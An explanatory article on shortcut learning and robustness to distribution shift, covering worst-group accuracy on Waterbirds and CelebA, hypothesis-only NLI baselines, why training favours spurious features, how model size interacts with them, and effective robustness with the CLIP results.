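# Shortcut learning and robustness to distribution shift as models scale

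## What a shortcut is and how it is detected

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model solves its training examples using a cue that is incidental to the task. The cue correlates with the right answer in the training data, so the model does well on that data and on anything similar. On data where the correlation doesn't hold, accuracy drops, sometimes to the level of guessing. The problem occurs in image recognition, language processing, medical imaging and hiring software.

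The standard example in vision is a neural network that sorts photographs into waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and landbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land, so the background alone predicts the answer most of the time. But a network that relies on the background will misclassify a mallard in front of a bamboo forest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on pictures of this kind in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but it reached only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

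In language, the best-known case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not reveal the right label. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises, and it correctly labeled 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a large dataset for the task. Always giving the most frequent label would have scored 34.3%.

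The core feature is the property that is meant to decide the label, such as the body of the bird or the relation between the two sentences. A shortcut, also called a spurious feature, is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when the data change, because it is not what the task is about. Examples are the water behind the bird and the word "not" in a hypothesis. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting birds by habitat, where the background is the right feature to use and the bird's own features are spurious. Some shortcuts exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water), while others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. A perfectly random sample of the world would remove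 the signature's correlation with the label, but waterbirds would still appear mostly near water.

### Why an ordinary test set misses it

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained model as a decision rule, which assigns an output to every input, and narrows down the possible rules. Most do not fit even the training examples. Some fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same sort, which is the overfitting that an ordinary test set is meant to detect. A smaller set also passes the ordinary test. It includes both the intended rule and rules built on shortcuts, but the shortcut rules fail when the data change.

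"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: use the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or use the position. A small network learned position. It did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the shape.

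An ordinary test set could not have exposed this. Researchers shuffle a pool of examples and hold some back for testing, so the cue and the label go together about as often in the test set as in the training set. If every star in the pool is at the top right or bottom left, a rule based on position and a rule based on shape give the same answer on every test picture, and no score can tell the two rules apart, even with a larger test set from the same pool. In real data the match is usually imperfect, so the test set contains a few exceptions, but they are as rare as in training and errors on them barely change the average score.

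The rules can give different results under a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source. Some shifts are unplanned. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Researchers can also create shifts on purpose, but a given shift exposes only the shortcuts it disturbs. For example, varying the size of stars and moons at random would break a rule that counts white pixels but would not affect a rule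 based on position.

### Counting group by group

Where researchers can name the shortcut in advance, they can look behind the average. Sagawa and colleagues divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, so that two kinds of bird and two backgrounds give four groups. Write acc(g) for the share of test examples in group g that the model labels correctly, and p(g) for that group's share of the data. Then:

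average accuracy = sum over all groups g of p(g) × acc(g)

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all groups g of acc(g)

In a hypothetical example, a model has to tell cows from camels in 1,000 test photographs. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand.

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Cow on sand | 20 | 8 | 40% |
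| Camel on sand | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Camel on grass | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

Average accuracy is 96.5% and worst-group accuracy is 40%. The average barely reflects the failure, since classifying all twenty cows on sand correctly would raise it only to 97.7%. If the four groups were equally common, with the same accuracy in each, the average would fall to about 77%. If every photograph showed a cow on sand, it would fall to 40%, the worst-group accuracy. No mixture of the four groups can give a lower average, provided that the examples inside each group stay the same.

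That condition does not always hold. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests in which the make-up of a minority group changes, such as its mix of bird species. One earlier method scored slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change.

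Much of this work uses two image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that used only the background would get 95% of these training pictures right. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the same rule would score 50%. Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. The network scored 60.0% on its worst group, where a rule that used only the background would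 score zero, so a network can rely on a shortcut partially.

CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities, labelled by whether the person is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. About 2% of the men are blond, compared with 24% of the women, so gender predicts hair colour much more reliably for men than for women. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. The test set has only 180 blond men, which makes the worst-group figure uncertain by several points, but this is small compared with the gap of more than 50 points between the two accuracies.

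Sagawa and colleagues trained on the same images with an objective that lowers the loss of the worst-performing groups instead of the average loss, and combined it with measures that keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly. In a comparison where they tuned each method, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2 points, respectively. The images evidently contained enough information about the core feature, even for the rare groups, but ordinary training made poor use of it, partly because shortcuts are often easier to learn. However, the method requires a group label for every training example, so someone must first identify the shortcut.

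### Withholding half of the input

The hypothesis-only test requires less foresight. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure. Researchers keep one part of the input, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and measure its accuracy on the stripped test set. If that part should not be enough to predict the label but accuracy is still well above chance, that part leaks information about the label.

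The leak in SNLI comes from how crowd workers wrote its sentences. They received a photo caption and had to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many used a negation in the false sentence, added a purpose or a cause in the possible one, and replaced "dog" with "animal" in the true one. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in the workers' instructions did some of this too, changing two dogs in a field to animals outdoors.

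The cue is still easy to find. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) found that ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, scored 61.6% without the premise and 89.4% with it, where guessing gives 33.3%. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses under the original instructions. Classifiers given only the hypothesis scored 86% to 96% on these, against 72% on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its contradictions.

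The test shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on both sentences may or may not rely on it, so the test doesn't establish that 61.6 of the 89.4 points come from the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, checked whether models rely on such shortcuts by rewriting premises by hand so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A RoBERTa model trained on full SNLI pairs got 76% to 90% of the edited pairs right for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% for neutral pairs that had become entailments, so it usually used the premise but not always. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that models trained on the full input may still rely on just part of it, depending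 on the task and the data.

Another way to test the model itself is to compare its accuracy across groups of examples. Sagawa and colleagues split MultiNLI, a related dataset, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the worst group.

A low score on the hypothesis-only test does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng and colleagues gave the model the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, a word that looks useless to a human reader. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the hypothesis-only model had gotten wrong.

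### What grows when a model scales

Large models often lose less accuracy than small ones when the data change, but this does not by itself show that scale cures shortcut learning. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the amount of training data, or the training compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes). Researchers could train a bigger network on the same bird photographs, train the same network on more photographs, or train the same network for longer. There is no obvious reason why these changes should affect a shortcut in the same way, and a comparison between a small commercial model and a large one may vary all three at once.

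The diversity of training data also matters separately from its quantity. A Waterbirds training set built the same way but ten times larger would contain 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56. The extra exceptions might help the network learn, but the background would predict the label exactly as well as before. Adding a few thousand photographs of waterbirds in zoos, gardens and car parks would increase the dataset far less, but would make the background less predictive of the label. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear simply because a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

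Large models usually go through pretraining, a broad first training on a large dataset, and often through fine-tuning, a later training on a narrower task. Pretraining does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. The networks that failed on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI were all pretrained before Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned them. Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on that task's examples. A zero-shot model cannot have learned the link between bird and background from the Waterbirds training set, although its pretraining pictures may well contain a similar link. Comparing a fine-tuned small model with a zero-shot large one therefore reflects differences in training as well as size. Larger models also tend to score higher on ordinary tests, so some researchers measure effective robustness, the accuracy under a shift beyond what in-distribution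 accuracy predicts.

All this leaves a narrower question than whether large models are more robust than small ones: which shortcut failures does scale remove?

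## Why training picks the shortcut, and what a larger network changes

Relying on a shortcut can make a model more accurate if it recognises the core feature poorly. Suppose a model has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, half of each, and the background matches the bird in 95% of them. The model recognises backgrounds perfectly but identifies the bird's shape with only 90% accuracy, and the two cues err independently. If the shape looks like a landbird's but the background is water, the model should answer "waterbird", because the background is the more reliable cue.

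A landbird produces this combination with probability 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 (a correctly read shape and an unusual background). A waterbird produces it with probability 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 (a misread shape and a usual background). The probability that the bird is a landbird is therefore 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32, so the model should follow the background. Its average accuracy will be 95%, compared with 90% if it always followed the shape, but it will misclassify every bird on an unusual background.

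Now let the model read shapes with 99% accuracy. The two probabilities become 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 and 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, the odds are 99 to 19, and the probability of the shape's class is 0.84. The model should follow the shape. Nobody has changed the photographs or the training objective; the model has only become better at seeing birds. In general, if s is the accuracy of the shape reading and b is the share of pictures where the background matches, then in a conflict

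log-odds of the shape's class = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(b / (1 − b))

and the choice flips where s equals b, here at 95%.

So better perception alone can reverse the choice, which is one reason to expect some shortcut failures to fade as models improve. But the best predictor still uses both cues. The 99% model should give its answer a probability of 84% when the cues conflict and 99.95% when they agree. If reeds hide half of a bird and the shape reading is only 80% reliable for that picture, the shape gives odds of 4 to 1 and the background gives 19 to 1, so the model should follow the background when they conflict.

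The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For the 99% model, the loss averages 0.056 if the model uses shape alone and 0.030 if it uses both cues, so training on these photographs still favours some use of the background. This would stop only if the model identified shape perfectly, or if the background matched the bird in only half of the pictures.

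### Easy cues come first

The calculation assumes that a model weighs its cues correctly, and neural networks often don't. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels (95% for the background above), and it is the only one of the two that the calculation uses. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input.

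To vary the two separately, Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data from a pair of hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label in 90% of cases. They wrote both numbers into a 100-dimensional input, each along its own random direction, and multiplied the shortcut by some factor, such as 64. This makes the shortcut more prominent in the input without adding information about the label. They compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the same data. That classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent, so they counted only the network's excess reliance as shortcut bias.

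When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. The same happened with simple pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied more on the object that covered more pixels, even when the smaller object predicted the label better. This may partly explain why backgrounds cause so many errors, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the bird does.

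The bias also depended on the architecture. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones on the same data. The networks were small and the data had only two features, so the depth result is weak evidence about large pretrained models, but it is a reason not to assume that adding layers will help.

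The order in which a network learns seems to explain much of why it relies on an easy feature when a better one is present. Networks train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The stochastic version (SGD) computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2023) showed that a network's outputs early in training already separate examples that contain a spurious feature from those that don't. If that feature has little noise, it later determines the output on most examples almost by itself.

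*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the process from start to finish in a case simple enough for a proof. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The first two entries decide the label, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither entry predicts the label alone, so a network has to combine them to use this core feature. The third entry is the shortcut. It equals the label in all but a small share of examples, and a network can use it directly. The remaining entries are random. Unlike the shape reading in the worked example, the core feature is never wrong, so a network could classify every example correctly without the shortcut.

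The network nevertheless learns the shortcut first. Early in training, the weights for both features grow roughly exponentially, but the shortcut's head start is larger by a factor of about the square root of the input's length. After a short time, the network's output matches the third entry on almost every input. During the second phase, which takes up most of training, the network already classifies almost all examples correctly and confidently, so they contribute very little to each weight adjustment. These examples also contain the first two entries and could otherwise have helped the network learn the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on the common examples and zero on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

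The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. In Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, the share stays at 5%. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In a simulated run with 10% exceptions, the true rule remained suppressed. With a larger share, several neurons learned the true rule around step 500, and the network ended up with some neurons devoted to that rule and others still devoted to the shortcut.

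The idealised calculation suggests why the share matters so much. With 5% exceptions, the network's confidence in the shortcut stops growing at odds of 19 to 1, the same odds that the background had in the worked example. From then on the weight for the true rule grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ)

where λ is the share of exceptions. This comes to 0.28 for 5% exceptions and 0.09 for 1%, so the network would need roughly three times as long in the second case. On this account, rare exceptions delay the core feature, and whether a network learns it depends partly on how long training lasts.

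### Noise in training works against the shortcut

Some training choices can weaken this preference. Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, report that SGD reduces reliance on shortcuts, and that the effect grows with larger learning rates (the size of each adjustment) and smaller batches. Gradient descent on the full dataset did not reduce this reliance and sometimes increased it. They prove the effect for linear models and observe it in deep networks on several benchmarks. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, also found that large learning rates made networks more robust to shortcuts across a range of datasets and architectures. The 2025 workshop paper *The Silent Helper* reports that better overall generalisation does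 not fully explain the gain in worst-group accuracy.

It is less clear why the noise helps. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers an intuition based on a dataset where some of the dogs are huskies in snow and no other animal appears in snow. A batch without huskies in snow does not strengthen the link between "dog" and "snow", and if the adjustments are large enough, each such batch moves the network away from that link. This makes sense for an accidental association that occurs in a few pictures, but it fits Waterbirds badly, because a random batch of 128 training pictures contains about 28 waterbirds on water, and practically every batch contains some.

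The same textbook mentions another account that seems to fit better. SGD with a moderately small learning rate behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients in each batch. A network that relies on the background will be confidently wrong about the occasional waterbird on land, which produces a large gradient in the batch containing that picture. Barsbey and colleagues also traced the benefit of large learning rates to confident errors on the exceptions.

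This is consistent with the XOR proof, which also concerns SGD. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume small learning rates and very large batches (5,000 examples for inputs of length 100 in their simulations), so their SGD has little noise. But the benefit is limited, because networks trained by SGD with ordinary batch sizes still fail on Waterbirds, as results later in this section show.

### A larger network on the same pictures

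A network with more parameters could detect shapes better, which should help given the odds above, but it can also memorise more individual pictures. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of enlarging a network without changing its training data. Overparameterization means making a model much larger than necessary to fit every training example.

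They gave extra weight to the rare groups instead of using ordinary training, multiplying the loss on each example by one over its group's share of the data. Waterbirds has 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds on land, so each of the 56 counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498. All four groups then have the same total weight, and the background matches the bird only half of the time in the weighted data, down from 95%. A model therefore does best by relying on the bird's shape, even if it recognizes shapes poorly.

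For CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs, they trained ten-layer networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each picture through a fixed pretrained network, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a simple classifier on those. They also built a synthetic dataset. The table gives worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy.

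| Dataset | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | about 55% |

Average test error improved with size in all three cases, so anyone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

The smallest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the worst group even in training. The large networks classified every training picture correctly, including all those of blond men, but misclassified most new pictures of blond men. They seem to have relied on details peculiar to individual training pictures, such as noise, which Sagawa and colleagues call memorising.

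This explains how a large network can fit the exceptions without learning the core feature, but not why it does so. The large network could have learned the same patterns as the small network and memorised only the pictures those patterns got wrong.

The synthetic dataset has 3,000 training points, and the spurious attribute agrees with the label in 90% of them. Each point consists of 200 numbers. A hundred of them carry the core feature, and each equals the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with a variance of 100. The other hundred carry the spurious attribute in the same way, but with a noise variance of only 1. Averaging a hundred numbers divides the noise variance by 100, so the average of the core numbers has a noise variance of 1, and its sign gives the correct label about 84% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers has a noise variance of 0.01 and identifies the spurious attribute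 practically without error.

Suppose a model must fit all 3,000 points. If it relies on the spurious attribute, it has to memorise the 300 exceptions. If it relies on the core feature, it has to memorise the points where noise gives the wrong answer, about 480 (16%). Sagawa and colleagues propose that large models favour whichever solution memorises the fewest points, which here is the shortcut. A small model can't memorise 300 points, and ignoring them would greatly increase its loss because they carry half of the total weight, so it has to rely on the core feature.

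Under this hypothesis, balancing the groups should reverse the result. If the spurious attribute agrees with the label in only half of the points, a model that relies on it would have to memorise 1,500 of them, while a model that relies on the core feature would still have to memorise only about 480. In simulations with balanced groups, large models did better on the worst group than every small model. Increasing the majority share or making the spurious features less noisy made larger size more harmful. Small models did better than large ones only when the spurious features were at least as informative as the core ones. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with pure noise, larger size no longer did harm.

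The count of memorised points is only a rough guide, because a model can mix the two features. Sagawa and colleagues made the argument exact for a simpler linear model. Among all the classifiers that fit the training data, training converges on the one with the smallest weights, measured by their sum of squares. Memorising a point requires a large weight on that point's own noise, so every memorised point adds to the sum. For a classifier that uses the spurious feature, the sum can be kept to an amount that grows with the number of exceptions, whereas for one that uses only the core feature, it grows with the size of the whole dataset. When exceptions are rare enough, the classifier that uses the spurious feature has the smaller sum, so training favours it. The theorem guarantees a worst-group error of at least two thirds for sufficiently large models, but it assumes a majority share of at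 least 99.95%, far more extreme than in Waterbirds or CelebA, where the evidence is experimental.

The linear analysis also explains why the extra weight on rare groups stops working. In a large enough model, the classifier with the smallest weights is the same whether or not the researchers weighted the examples. Roughly speaking, once a network fits a picture almost perfectly, its loss is so close to zero that multiplying it by 62 still leaves it close to zero.

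Sagawa and colleagues got better results by removing pictures at random from the larger groups until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small network trained on all the data with weights. Removing pictures changes the proportion of exceptions in the data, and so changes how much memorising each solution requires. After the removal, larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average, on both image datasets and the synthetic data. This approach also needs group labels.

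### The same growth under ordinary training

Most people who train a model do not have group labels and minimise the average loss. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied this situation for several families of image networks and for BERT, a language model. They varied depth and width, and compared pretrained networks with randomly initialised ones.

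Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any of these settings. Networks trained from scratch performed about the same on that group as they grew. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words predict the label. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. On CelebA, size made no significant difference even with pretraining.

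This only appears to conflict with Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing network size more than doubled the worst-group error on CelebA. They were comparing large networks with small ones that did unusually well because of the weighting. Networks they trained without the weights did badly on the worst group at every size. Under ordinary training, a small network has a low loss if it follows the background and gets the few exceptions wrong. It never learns to handle the exceptions, so enlarging it can't take that ability away.

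The random-combination setup for Waterbirds gives the cleanest comparison, because Pham and colleagues repeated it under ordinary training. In their runs, the worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed at around 50% beyond a thousand features. With weights, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group error of 26.6% for a model with 90 features and at least 42.4% for the large models. Weighting makes a big difference to the small models and much less to the large ones, as the linear analysis predicts.

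The worked example suggests a separate explanation for the improvement in pretrained networks, although Pham and colleagues did not test it. A larger pretrained network may be better at recognising birds, and as it gets better at reading shape, its predictions should follow the shape more often when shape and background conflict. A larger network trained from scratch has to learn what birds look like from only 4,795 pictures, so its extra parameters may not improve its shape reading much. Larger pretrained networks did not improve on CelebA, so pretraining and size together don't always help. It would be useful to know whether those larger networks were any better at recognising hair colour.

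Increasing model size also helps much less than training with an objective that lowers the loss of the worst-performing groups. On Waterbirds, that objective brings worst-group accuracy above 80%, while Pham and colleagues list 39.5% for ordinary training with SGD and batches of 128. The difference is smaller on MultiNLI, where the worst group has 1,483 training examples. Ordinary training reaches 67.5% there, and the group-based objective reaches 77.7%. Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and the group-based method otherwise.

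### Rare tasks and rare exceptions

Another reason to expect large models to cope better with exceptions is that they are better at learning rare things in general. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) started from published scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and amount of training data. These laws imply that a small model would miss part of what a large one learns even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues then looked for the missing part in a mixture of simple artificial tasks, some common and some rare.

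In their setup, a network of width N has room for N features. At its best, it keeps those with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance for that task. Suppose a common task makes up half of the data and has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up 0.25% of the data and needs one feature of importance 1, which has a utility of 0.0025. The common task's fourteenth feature has a utility of about 0.0026 and its fifteenth about 0.0022. A network with room for fourteen features therefore uses them all for the common task, and one with room for fifteen also learns the rare task. If the rare task were four times as frequent, room for eight would be enough.

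According to Huang and colleagues, common tasks also keep changing a network during training as long as it has something left to learn about them. In a narrow network, these changes never stop, and they erase what it learns from a rare example before the next one arrives. A wide network learns the common tasks nearly completely, so they then change it only slightly, and the effects of rare examples can accumulate. To check this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied proportionally more examples of it to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks lost almost everything they had learned about the task during each gap, while wide ones kept enough to build on.

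Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They inserted two invented tasks into ordinary training text, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one every ten batches. One task was comparing tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Larger models learned the tasks from rarer examples. They also solved examples that had not appeared in training, so they had done more than memorise. In a model with 20 million parameters, the adjustments from ordinary text often ran along the same direction as those for the comparison task and disrupted them. In a model with a billion parameters, the two sets of adjustments were almost independent. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest current models, and they present their account as one of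 several complementary explanations of why size helps.

The 56 waterbirds on land are rare too, so a wide network may well retain more from each of them. But the theory assumes that different tasks use entirely separate features, and that the network has a separate output for each task. A waterbird on land is an exception within a task that the network is already learning. It has the same two possible labels as every other picture, and the network has come to associate its background with landbirds. Extra width gives a rare task its own space, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the bird's label and its background.

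When the common tasks in the mixture stop changing the network, this only helps the rare task. In Waterbirds it also has a drawback, because the common pictures show the shapes of birds too. Once a network classifies them confidently from the background, they contribute little to its learning of shape, as happened with the true rule in the XOR proof. The network must then learn shape mostly from the exceptions, and 56 pictures may be few enough for a large network to memorise.

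The closest experiments suggest that retaining the exceptions is not enough by itself. Pham and colleagues trained their image networks on Waterbirds for 100 passes, so each network was trained on every exception 100 times. Among those that started from random weights, the larger ones still did no better on the worst group. In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, larger models did worse on the exceptions when these made up a tenth of the data, but better when they made up half.

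## Effective robustness and the CLIP result

Researchers can measure worst-group accuracy only if they know which shortcut they are looking for. Nobody can list every cue a network might use to classify photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so studies of large image models usually use a cruder measure, the accuracy a model loses when tested on pictures from a new source. These losses follow a surprisingly regular pattern, and the best-known evidence that large pretrained models are robust comes from CLIP, which did not fit this pattern.

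Most of this work starts with ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

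Humans do about as well on ImageNetV2, a close copy of the ImageNet test set, as on the original, but networks do worse. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models, including 78 standard ones trained on ImageNet without any special measure for robustness. All 78 lost accuracy on ImageNetV2, by a predictable amount. On a suitable scale, a straight line through the standard models accounted for practically all of the variation in their ImageNetV2 accuracy and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet.

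*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports the same regularity in satellite images, wildlife photographs and several other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line as deep networks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of training data (from 1% to 80% of the full set) moved models along the line but not off it.

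### Distance from the line

If shifted accuracy rises with ordinary accuracy, a high score on ImageNetV2 does not show that a model is especially robust. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced effective robustness, which measures how far a model's shifted accuracy is above the line. They fit the line on the logit scale, which keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%. The logit of an accuracy x is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

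logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

The baseline models determine w and b. If w were 1 and b were −ln 3, for example, the shift would divide every baseline model's odds of a correct answer by three.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Prediction from the line | Effective robustness |
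|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small baseline | 75% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Larger model, same data | 90% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Small model, new training method | 75% | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

Both of the other models are more accurate than the small baseline under the shift. The larger one has the highest shifted accuracy of the three, and it loses 15 points of accuracy compared with the baseline's 25. But the line predicts this drop for a model with 90% ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness is zero. A large model can therefore lose less accuracy than a small one without having any effective robustness.

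A larger model can rely less on shortcuts than a small one and still have zero effective robustness. In the earlier example of birds and backgrounds, a model that recognized shapes better could be expected to stop following the background when the two cues conflicted. If all the baseline models make that change as they improve, it becomes part of the line, and the measure subtracts it.

Effective robustness is not always useful. Taori and colleagues tested models that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to cause mistakes. On a test of whether a model's answers stay correct across neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But among ResNet-50 networks, those with adversarial training averaged 8.5 points lower accuracy on the shifted frames than those without it. Adversarial training had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much that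 the line predicted very low accuracy for them on the shifted frames.

On ImageNetV2 and similar datasets, almost none of the techniques that Taori and colleagues tested produced effective robustness. The main exceptions were some models trained on far more data, and their gains were small. Models trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points higher than expected from their ImageNet accuracy, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored slightly lower than expected.

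### The CLIP experiment

Larger gains came from a different kind of training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a family of models developed at OpenAI. The researchers collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text, and trained two networks together. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. The training objective rewards similar lists for real pairs and penalises them for mismatched pairs. Each training batch contains 32,768 real pairs, which give about a billion mismatched combinations.

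CLIP can then classify pictures without training on ImageNet. The text network converts each class name, in a phrase such as "A photo of a banana", into a list of numbers. The image network converts the picture into another list, and CLIP chooses the class whose list is most similar. With 80 phrasings combined, the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

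Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch, two sets of video frames, and ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes about five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on the ordinary ImageNet test. Zero-shot CLIP reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%.

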